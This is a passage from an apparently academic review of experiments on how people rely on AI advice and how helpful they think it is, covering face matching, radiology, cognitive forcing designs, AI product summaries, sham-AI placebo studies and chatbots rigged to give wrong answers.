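Showing the AI's output before people answer is closer to everyday use, but researchers then can't tell whether people would have agreed with the AI anyway. The framework of Guo and colleagues assumes that people can make their own prediction and that researchers have access to it. Someone who reads an AI's draft before forming any view may never make their own prediction.

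Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer solves this problem, but it may also change the reliance that researchers are trying to measure. People may stick with an answer because they have already given it, or because reopening a finished task takes effort. They may also think harder than they would with the AI's answer in front of them.

### How much agreement is coincidence

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which people living in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real face recognition model, which was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

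In the last of the three experiments, 86 people each judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the faces, and 40 on which they answered first. When people answered first, the verdict appeared only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. Compared with working without AI, seeing the verdict from the start multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.87, and answering first multiplied them by 2.19. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

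People who answered before seeing the AI's verdict gave the same answer as the AI on 89 per cent of the pairs where it was right and 26 per cent of those where it was wrong. If the verdict had been on the screen, a researcher would have counted all of these matches as agreement with the AI, and might have mistaken the 26 per cent for over-reliance.

Kokje and colleagues report each type of error as a share of all decisions. The next table shows them recalculated as shares of the pairs on which the AI was right or wrong.

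| | Verdict shown from the start | Person answers first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer wrong | 6% | 4% |
| AI wrong, final answer also wrong | 28% | 38% |
| – wrong before seeing the verdict | unknown | 26% |
| – switched to the wrong verdict | unknown | 12% |

Kokje and colleagues count the 28 per cent as over-reliance when the AI's advice came first, but only the 12 per cent when people answered first, so by their measure answering first cut over-reliance by more than half. But the 28 per cent includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. Comparing final answers reverses the result, because people who answered first ended up sharing the AI's mistake more often. Kokje and colleagues note this reversal, but still conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. The final answers in this experiment support neither claim.

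When the AI contradicted people's first answers, they switched in 59 per cent of the cases where it was right and 16 per cent of those where it was wrong. Assuming that about 26 per cent of people would have made the AI's mistake unaided in both orders, a wrong verdict misled people on another 12 per cent of pairs when it contradicted their answer, but on only another 2 or 3 per cent when it was shown from the start. An explicit disagreement may be harder to ignore than a label in the corner of the screen. These estimates are rough because each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each order.

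Kokje and colleagues also asked people how confident they were after the AI contradicted them. People who rightly rejected the AI's advice were more confident than those who made a mistake, but people who rightly accepted it, and so corrected an error, were not. People can therefore gain accuracy from AI without feeling surer of their answer. Kokje and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt helped.

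### Why people ask for advice

The other two experiments let people decide whether to see the AI's information. In the first, 80 people judged 160 pairs, half with the AI's verdict shown and half with a key they could press to reveal it. They pressed it on 27 per cent of the pairs. Making the verdict optional multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.82 to 1.05, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

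People followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. Asking may not have caused this, because people chose when to ask. They probably asked when they were unsure, and unsure people have less reason to resist advice. Only an experiment that randomly granted or refused requests could separate the effect of asking from the effect of being unsure.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, but for half the pairs they had to press a key to see a score for how similar the faces were. They pressed it for 13 per cent of those pairs, and on these they followed the verdict less often than when the score appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict. A request can therefore come before either more reliance or less, so counting requests measures reliance poorly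 and perceived help even worse.

### Radiologists who saw the AI before or after answering

An earlier experiment, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, and to say how useful the AI was. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their diagnosis.

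Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 per cent of findings when they saw its assessment immediately and on 89 per cent when they answered first. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so the radiologist and the AI could agree by both reporting nothing. For findings that the AI flagged as present, the figures were 71 and 65 per cent, a wider gap.

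Fogliato and colleagues also looked for the AI's influence without using radiologists' first answers. The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60 per cent. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike, so a jump in how often radiologists reported them suggests that the flag influenced their reports. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the flags immediately and 11 points for those who answered first. The second group rarely revised their answers, so most of their jump probably came from differences between the X-rays themselves. The 13-point gap between the groups is a better guide to what early flags added.

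Radiologists who answered first changed only 5 per cent of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, compared with 44 per cent in the face-matching experiment. One reason may be that the radiologists had to go back over 33 findings to revise their answers, while revising a face judgement took one keypress after the computer had pointed out the conflict. How firmly people hold to a first answer seems to depend on how the experiment presents the disagreement, so a low switching rate does not always mean that people are stubborn or distrust the AI.

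Seeing the AI's assessments early made little difference to accuracy (91 against 90 per cent), because people moved towards the wrong assessments as well as the right ones. On findings that experts tend to agree about, the early group was right more often when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent) and less often when the AI was wrong (62 against 66 per cent).

The order seems to have made more difference to perceived help. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start called it useful on 36 per cent of the X-rays, compared with 17 per cent for those who answered first. The gap is large, but with 19 people it could arise by chance about one time in nine. There is stronger evidence of a difference in how much the radiologists felt the AI had sped them up. Those who saw its answer from the start agreed more strongly that it had made them faster, averaging 4.2 out of 7 against 2.5.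 Yet both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

The low rating for speed may be accurate, because an AI that appears after the diagnosis can't speed it up. It is unclear whether the higher rating was accurate, because no group worked without AI. The same AI output received different ratings depending on when it appeared, so researchers can't treat a helpfulness rating as a fixed property of a tool.

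The order also affected how often radiologists wanted a second opinion. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for those who answered first. These rates varied considerably between individuals, but they suggest that the AI can leave a diagnosis unchanged while making the radiologist less willing to settle on it alone, an effect that switching rates don't measure.

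### Whether people dislike designs that make them think

Some designers delay advice to make people think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

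In the first of three forcing designs, people answered and could then update their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. Other people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, some with a note of the AI's confidence, and others worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people with the forcing designs agreed with it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for people who saw its suggestion immediately. People with the forcing designs chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49 per cent for those without AI. Across all the questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

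These figures pool the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the result is not specific evidence for asking people to answer first. Comparing answering first with waiting would help separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of having time to think. But each person saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference.

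The paper is often remembered for the trade-off described in its abstract, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The averages support this much less strongly than the abstract's wording suggests.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 | no |
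| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.78 | 3.62 | no |
| Found the task difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 | no |
| Found the system complex | 2.64 | 2.95 | yes |

The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the AI less, or were less keen to use it, did better when it was wrong. But this pattern could appear even if every design were equally popular, because people who distrust an AI for any reason are less likely to follow its bad advice.

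Only people who enjoy effortful thinking, whom Buçinca and colleagues identified with a short questionnaire, clearly liked one kind of design more than the other. In that half of the sample, the forcing designs lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. This half also had the clearest drop in over-reliance, from 77 to 57 per cent. The other half rated both kinds of design about equally.

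Later studies have not settled whether people generally dislike such designs. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who answered first were less willing to use the tool in their jobs (3.2 against 4.2 out of 7), but this difference could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues tested similar designs but did not measure whether people liked them. The evidence that the forcing designs made a system seem more complex is stronger than the evidence that they made it unpopular.

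Buçinca and colleagues suggested using the forcing designs only on the few decisions where they would help most. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later work on systems that learn to show AI support only when they predict it will improve the decision. Two teams reported that people with such systems outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the kind of support should depend on the task and the evidence people have for checking the AI.

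### AI summaries before and after the evidence

People often see an AI's conclusion before the material it is based on, for example when a shopping site puts an AI summary above its customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the order matters. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants read each product's description and rated, from 1 to 5, how they felt about it and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. Half then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone repeated the ratings after each source.

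The researchers edited the summaries so that each product had a positive and a negative version, and paired them with positive or negative reviews. The two sources therefore sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The researchers could then measure influence as the number of points a rating moved in the direction of the source a person had just read.

An AI summary shifted people's feelings about a product by about 0.89 points when they read it before the reviews and 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. Their likelihood of buying the product shifted by 0.82 and 0.38 points, respectively. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews.

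Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which the first thing people learn keeps influencing their judgement. That may be partly right, but they measured how much ratings changed after each source, not how close the final rating stayed to the first one. A summary also adds less information when people have already read the reviews, so a smaller change may be sensible. Reviews kept their full influence when read after the summary, which doesn't suggest that people were stuck on the summary. The greater danger is that shoppers who have read a summary will skip the reviews, which participants in this experiment could not do.

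Negative summaries influenced people much more than positive ones did. Among people who read the summary first, a negative one shifted feelings by about 1.5 points and a positive one by about 0.3. If the product description had already made a good impression, ratings had more room to fall than to rise, which could explain some of this difference.

After each product, participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 16 per cent of cases, but it had shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in 27 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance", meaning that people did not realise how much the AI had influenced them.

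Another explanation is that people ranked the sources by how confident each one made them, rather than by how much it changed their rating. Suppose a summary raises a shopper's rating of a camera from 3 to 5, the top of the scale, and four detailed reviews then confirm it. The reviews can't raise the rating any further, so they have no measured influence, though they may be what convinced the shopper to buy the camera. The shopper could then be right to rank the reviews as the most helpful source. Measuring only changes in the rating misses the confidence that a source adds to a judgement already made.

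People did tend to rank a source higher when it had moved them more, but the correlations were weak (0.22 to 0.25 in absolute value), and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The experiment is still one of the few to measure both reliance and perceived help for the same decisions, and its results suggest that neither is a good substitute for the other.

### Combining answers without showing the advice

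If early advice draws people into the AI's mistakes and late advice often fails to correct their own, another option is not to show the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a person and an AI answer independently. If the two agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining answers from ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 judgements about skin cancer, fake videos, news headlines and other matters. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall.

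The gain came from how each method settled disagreements between a person and the AI. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, advised people did better. They kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person agreed with the first person 47 per cent of the time.

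For example, suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI in 80. Both are right in 56, only the person in 14 and only the AI in 24. The average rates from the ten datasets would then give:

| | Shown the AI's advice | Second person breaks ties |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (56 cases) | 56 | 56 |
| Only the person right (14 cases) | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Only the AI right (24 cases) | 8.2 | 17.0 |
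| Total correct | 75.4 | 79.6 |

In this example, the loss from showing advice is almost entirely due to under-reliance. Advised people score higher than the 70 they would score alone, but they pass up about two thirds of the available corrections. Research that measures only how often people accept wrong output does not capture this loss, and a design that made people more sceptical could increase it.

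However, hiding the advice does not account for the whole gain. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, and a second opinion may improve accuracy whether or not anyone has seen the AI's answer. A fairer comparison would also give people who see the advice a second opinion when they disagree with the AI. In five datasets where Berger and colleagues could compare people by skill, relying on a weak second person produced slightly worse results than showing the first person the advice.

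Independent answers, which people give without seeing the AI's output, provide a benchmark for measuring reliance. They show how often people and the AI agree by coincidence and how accurate the two could be together. They do not measure perceived help, because these people have no AI output to rate.

### Estimating the missing first answer

Many tools show AI output throughout, and asking users to answer first would change how people use them. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a statistical method for estimating what people would have answered alone. In the experiment, 60 online workers identified objects in distorted photographs, choosing among 16 categories such as "cat" and "truck". They alternated between 48 pictures with the AI's suggestions shown and 16 without.

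The pictures without AI show how able each person is and how hard each picture is. The model combines these into p, the probability that a given person would identify a given picture correctly without AI:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s × a − d

Here, *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the picture's difficulty, and *s* is how strongly the picture separates able people from less able ones. No one has to see the same picture twice, because other people's answers show how hard it is.

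The model then assumes that people keep their own answer if it matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to the AI's with probability w. When the AI is right, the probability of a correct final answer is therefore:

p + (1 − p) × w

Suppose a person would correctly identify 60 per cent of a set of pictures alone, and gets 84 per cent right when the AI shows the correct answer. If w is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, then 0.84 = 0.60 + 0.40 × w, so w is 0.60. The person agrees with the AI on 84 per cent of the pictures but switches in only 60 per cent of disagreements. When the AI is wrong, a similar equation accounts for the chance that the person would have made the same mistake alone. The full model also lets w vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy.

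Tejeda and colleagues checked the method against 75 other people who answered before seeing the AI. The researchers could see directly when these people switched answers, and the switches followed the patterns the model had inferred for the first group. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. Final accuracy was also similar in the two orders. With three versions of the AI, it was 57, 62 and 68 per cent when the AI was present from the start, and 56, 61 and 65 per cent when people answered first. Asking for a first answer therefore does not seem to have distorted reliance much in this task. But participants were told the correct answer after every picture, so they could learn when to trust the AI, which users can seldom do.

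The model's main weakness is its assumption that people's own judgement is as accurate with the AI's answer on the screen as without it. Someone who sees the word "truck" may barely look at the picture. If the person in the example would have identified only 40 per cent of the pictures with that little attention, the same 84 per cent accuracy would mean a switching rate of 0.73, not 0.60. The model would therefore underestimate reliance among people who had stopped thinking for themselves.

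The model also assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other categories, although people are more likely to mistake a dog for a bear than for an oven. If the AI tends to make the same mistakes, the model will count some of the shared ones as reliance. The model also needs some trials without AI from comparable people on comparable tasks, which a company's usage logs rarely contain. The method is therefore best suited to experiments in which asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer would be disruptive, but giving them an occasional task without AI would not.

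### When to ask whether the AI helped

Perceived help can also depend on when people are asked about it. People who rate an AI immediately after using it can judge only how the work went, while those who first learn whether the answer was right may judge the AI by the result. Neither rating is wrong, but they measure different things. Ana called the chatbot useless when it changed her answer about the kettle, but she might have rated it more generously if her manager had then confirmed the 30-day limit.

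Asking people about the AI's help before the task measures the help they expect, and they may then act to match what they said. When asked afterwards, people who switched to the AI's answer may conclude that it must have helped. A correlation between reliance and perceived help could therefore come partly from the order in which researchers measured them.

None of the experiments by Fogliato, Buçinca, Kokje, Wang, Tejeda and their colleagues varied when these questions were asked, so they can't be used to estimate the size of such effects. Fogliato and colleagues asked about usefulness after each X-ray, Buçinca and colleagues asked for ratings after each block of 13 questions, and Wang and colleagues asked for rankings after the final judgement of each product. Participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues also tried two designs in turn, so their second ratings may partly reflect a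 comparison with the first design.

The radiologists' answers give some reason to think that the apparent effect of order on perceived help depends on when researchers ask about it. Over the first five X-rays, the share that the radiologists called useful differed by less than 10 percentage points between those who saw the AI immediately and those who answered first. Over the last five, the gap was as large as 30 points.

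## Experiments with no-AI, sham-AI and wrong-answer conditions

Fogliato and colleagues could not check whether the AI had made radiologists faster, because none of the radiologists worked without it. A group without AI is the simplest control for working out what an AI adds. Researchers can also replace the AI with one that does nothing, make its answers wrong at random, or present its advice as a person's.

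### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What differs | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI and no AI | The AI's output, and the belief that one has help | Measured benefit |
| Sham AI and no AI | The belief alone | The effect of expectation |
| Working AI and sham AI | The output alone | The benefit beyond expectation |
| Correct and faulty output | Whether the output is right | How strongly the output pulls people's answers |
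| The same advice labelled as an AI's and as a person's | The label | The effect of the source |

A sham AI is a system that researchers present as AI support but that gives none. Suppose people solve 60 per cent of a set of puzzles alone, 63 per cent with a sham AI and 75 per cent with a working one. The measured benefit is 15 percentage points, of which 3 come from expecting help and 12 from the AI's output. Researchers can split ratings in the same way. If people rate the sham AI 4 out of 7 for helpfulness and the working one 5, most of the working AI's rating does not depend on its output. The subtraction assumes that expecting help has the same effect with a working AI as with a sham one, which may be wrong if expectations stop influencing people once they can see real help.

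Researchers rarely compare a working system with a sham one. For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) searched a large library of computing papers for work on placebos. They found 27 relevant papers, only four of which made this comparison.

Researchers can measure how much people's answers depend on an AI's output by randomly varying whether that output is right or wrong. If people's accuracy differs between the two conditions, the output caused the difference, because chance alone decided when the AI was right or wrong. This comparison doesn't measure how useful the AI is in ordinary life, since the researchers choose how often it is wrong.

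### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people online and analysed the 255 who had understood the instructions and made a serious attempt. Participants had 45 seconds to unscramble each of 20 words. The researchers told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes, another that an AI would use a webcam to read their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and a third that they would have no support. In fact, everyone got the same words in random order.

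People who thought the AI was responding to their mistakes had higher expectations of their performance than people without support, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. Telling people that the AI tracked their stress through a webcam had no clear effect on either rating. Neither story improved the results. The groups solved 71 per cent of the puzzles with the AI that supposedly tracked mistakes, 68 per cent with the one for stress, and 71 per cent with no support. Neither story made the work feel less demanding, as measured by the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

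The second experiment had 100 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 75 of them. Everyone did 40 puzzles with the sham webcam AI and 40 without it, and this time the story about the AI raised their expectations. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 either way. On average, then, they predicted their score with the sham AI accurately and underestimated their score without it. Even after solving the puzzles, participants still rated their performance higher with the sham AI. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated how hard simple tasks would feel without AI.

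People who expected the most from the sham AI also tended to do better with it than without it (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues treat this as partial support for the idea that expectations improve performance, but practice could also explain it. Participants made their second forecast after finishing 40 puzzles, so those who had improved could expect more and solve more in whichever condition came second.

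### Telling people that the AI will make them worse

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a flattering description of an AI makes people believe it helps them and an unflattering one removes that belief. The 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace of the task to their stress. The researchers told about half of them that the system had improved people's performance, and the rest that it had worsened performance and was "unreliable" and "risky". Everyone did 200 trials with the sham AI on and 200 with it off.

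The description made no clear difference to expectations. People estimated their scores before and after the task, and the two estimates averaged 142 of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They actually got about 180 right in both cases.

Some of this optimism came from not taking in the warning. Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 more people online, and made about half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half expected only about 3 more correct answers with the AI than without it, while the others expected about 20 more. Those who had to answer the questions still leaned towards expecting better and faster work with the AI, at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no difference. These participants only reported their expectations and didn't do the task.

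Kloft and colleagues also found that people performed slightly better with the sham AI on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1 per cent of letters right instead of 89.4. Judging by a statistical model of decision-making, they took in information slightly faster, perhaps because they concentrated harder. If expectation caused the improvement, it should have been smaller in people who did not believe in the AI, but it did not vary with the belief people reported after the experiment. Only ten of the 64 said they hadn't believed in the AI at all, and some of them may have decided this after learning it was a sham.

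The effect is tiny, but it matters for interpreting other experiments. If believing that an AI is helping can change performance even slightly, a comparison between AI and no AI measures the combined effect of the output and the belief. A company deciding whether to buy a tool wants to know that combined effect, but testing whether the output itself helps requires a sham-AI condition.

### A computer mouse with no AI in it

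Some companies sell ordinary products as AI-powered, a practice known as AI washing. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) tested its effect on 28 students who used the same office mouse in three conditions. One condition had no supposed AI. In another, an AI supposedly predicted and smoothed the cursor's movements, and in the third, an AI supposedly adjusted the cursor using a sensor under the student's left hand. The researchers staged a small set-up error to make the connection to the AI look real.

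The students clicked back and forth between targets of different sizes and distances. Fitts' law, a long-established model of pointing, gives the difficulty of each movement in bits from the distance to the target, D, and the target's width, W:

difficulty = log₂(2D / W)

A target 1 centimetre wide and 8 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. A student who reaches it in 0.72 seconds has a throughput of 4 / 0.72, or about 5.6 bits per second. Throughput combines speed and accuracy, and each student made 675 clicks, which made the measurement precise.

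| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only the difference in expectations was reliable. One statistical test found a difference in usability, but a test better suited to the data did not. If the biosensor's lower usability score is real, it is probably because students had to keep one hand on a sensor. A sham can burden participants, so it should look and feel as much like the comparison condition as possible.

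### Why the effects after use are inconsistent

All three teams raised expectations, at least in some conditions. Workload did not reliably change in any of the experiments, but the other results after use seem to conflict. People still believed the AI had helped after the word puzzles and the letter task, but this belief didn't show up in the ratings of the mouse. One reason is that the teams asked different questions. Kosch and colleagues and Kloft and colleagues asked people to compare their performance with and without the AI. Von Felten and colleagues asked for a comparison before each task, but their questionnaires afterwards covered one condition at a time and did not mention the AI's help.

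In interviews, however, most students reported noticing some support, and they described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster". One was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements, although the mouse worked exactly as before. Interview questions about an AI prompt people to look for its effects, while a workload scale doesn't, so the same student could report no change on the scale but a clear improvement in the interview.

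The wording of the question can't explain everything. Kloft and colleagues asked participants directly whether the AI had improved their performance and made them more efficient. The average answers were close to neutral, even though the same participants estimated that they had got more letters right with the AI. People may hesitate to say in general terms that an AI helped them, but still assume that it did when they estimate their score.

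The evidence that people get from the task may also matter. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that the students' long familiarity with a mouse made them harder to mislead about how it felt. The study's small sample was also designed to detect only medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a smaller one. Participants in sham experiments know which condition is supposed to be better, so some may report an improvement to please the researcher. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the bias affects only the condition with the AI label.

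Even so, these experiments separate perceived help from reliance more clearly than correlations can. The sham AIs gave no answers, so participants had nothing to follow, yet many expected help and some believed they had received it. This applies most directly to AI that supposedly works in the background. A sham chatbot is much harder to build, because people could follow or learn from almost anything it said. Researchers studying chatbots more often vary whether the reply is correct.

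### A chatbot that is right or wrong at random

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

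The table shows the share of correct answers in the first experiment, which had 359 participants, and the third, which had 450.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by about 14. Participants opened the chat on about 54 per cent of the questions. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

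The figure of nearly 80 per cent covers only the questions on which people chose to open the chat, which they probably did more often when they were unsure or trusted AI. Across all the questions with a faulty chatbot, people consulted it and gave its wrong answer in about 42 per cent of cases (0.528 × 0.798). Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of first. Shaw and Nave did not collect answers before the chat, so they could not separate these people from those the chatbot misled.

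The 39.5-point gap between correct and faulty chatbots has neither problem. Whether the chatbot gave a correct or a wrong answer was random, and people could not know which they would get until they asked. If the chatbot's answer made no difference on questions where people left the chat closed, the whole gap must come from the 54 per cent on which they opened it. The gap on those questions would then be about 39.5 / 0.54, or 73 points. So the output very strongly influenced people who chose to consult it, and the estimate does not depend on how often they would have agreed with it by coincidence.

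The group without a chatbot also provides a baseline for estimating the measures of Schemmer and colleagues without asking anyone for a first answer. People alone were right 45.8 per cent of the time and people with a faulty chatbot 31.5 per cent of the time, so those with the faulty chatbot kept about 69 per cent of the right answers they would otherwise have given. With a correct chatbot, the share of wrong answers fell from 54.2 to 29.0 per cent, so people corrected about 46 per cent of their mistakes. These are net figures, since some people may have found the right answer because a bad explanation made them think. They suggest that participants missed more than half of the available corrections, partly because they often left the chat closed.

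People with the chatbot were also more confident. After all seven questions, they rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Some of the increase was justified, because they got about 51 per cent of the questions right, averaged over correct and faulty chatbot answers, which was slightly more than people without it. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it wasn't reliably lower among people who happened to get more faulty answers from the chatbot.

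### What incentives and feedback changed

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. When these participants opened the chat and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants without incentives or feedback. They also followed correct answers slightly more often. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback together reduced uncritical acceptance of the AI.

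The randomised comparison gives weaker support for this. Incentives and feedback raised accuracy whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent, and the largest rise, about 22 points, was on the question people answered without it. The difference in accuracy between people using correct and faulty chatbots hardly changed, falling from 37.8 points to 35.5. Compared with working alone, using a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and about 19 points with them. People who try harder know more of the answers, so there are more questions on which a faulty chatbot can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The estimates for working alone are less certain than the others because each person answered only one question that way.

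The experiment also cannot show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both. Money could make people check the chatbot's reasoning, while feedback could teach them that the chatbot was often wrong even if they never checked. A company trying to reduce over-reliance would need to know which one worked, because it could reward accuracy fairly easily but often could not tell staff immediately whether an answer was right.

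### Surrender or a reasonable expectation

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender do not recognise that they have adopted the AI's decision as their own.

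A simpler explanation is that participants expected the chatbot to be right. Nobody had told them that hidden instructions would make it fail about half the time. Suppose someone would get 46 per cent of these questions right alone and believes that the chatbot gets 90 per cent right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that only the chatbot is right is 0.54 × 0.90, or 0.486, and the chance that only the person is right is 0.46 × 0.10, or 0.046. When they disagree and one of them is right, the chatbot is more than ten times as likely to be the one who is right. Given that belief, it is reasonable to follow the chatbot and to feel surer afterwards. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a better system may be the best policy.

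It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from their data, because surrender is a way of thinking and they inferred it from answers. When the chatbot was wrong, they counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. By this count, 73 per cent of such cases were surrender and 20 per cent were offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot but still answered wrongly. But this method counts people as surrendering even if they read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already reached the same wrong answer alone. It also counts people as offloading if they rejected the chatbot's answer and worked out the correct one unaided, although they used nothing from the chatbot.

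The best evidence for surrender is that the pattern persisted with feedback. People with incentives and feedback could get about 64 per cent right alone, so a chatbot that was right half the time was not worth following blindly. Yet when they consulted it and it was wrong, they still accepted its answer 58 per cent of the time. But they had little chance to find out how unreliable it was. Each person had the chatbot for only six questions, and it would have been wrong on about three. Because people opened the chat on only some of these, a typical participant followed a wrong answer only about once.

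People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This fits both explanations, since they may have stopped thinking or may have expected the AI to be more accurate. To separate the two, researchers could tell participants how often the chatbot is right. People who follow it because they expect accuracy should do so much less when they learn that it is right only half the time, while those who have stopped thinking should hardly change. Researchers could also record whether participants can explain their answers afterwards.

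### When the AI is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tried to rule out sensible reliance by using an AI that was nearly always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), they report five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers.

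People without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 per cent in its replication. People with access to AI declined 6 and 3 per cent. When the groups with no money at stake are pooled, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2 per cent. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

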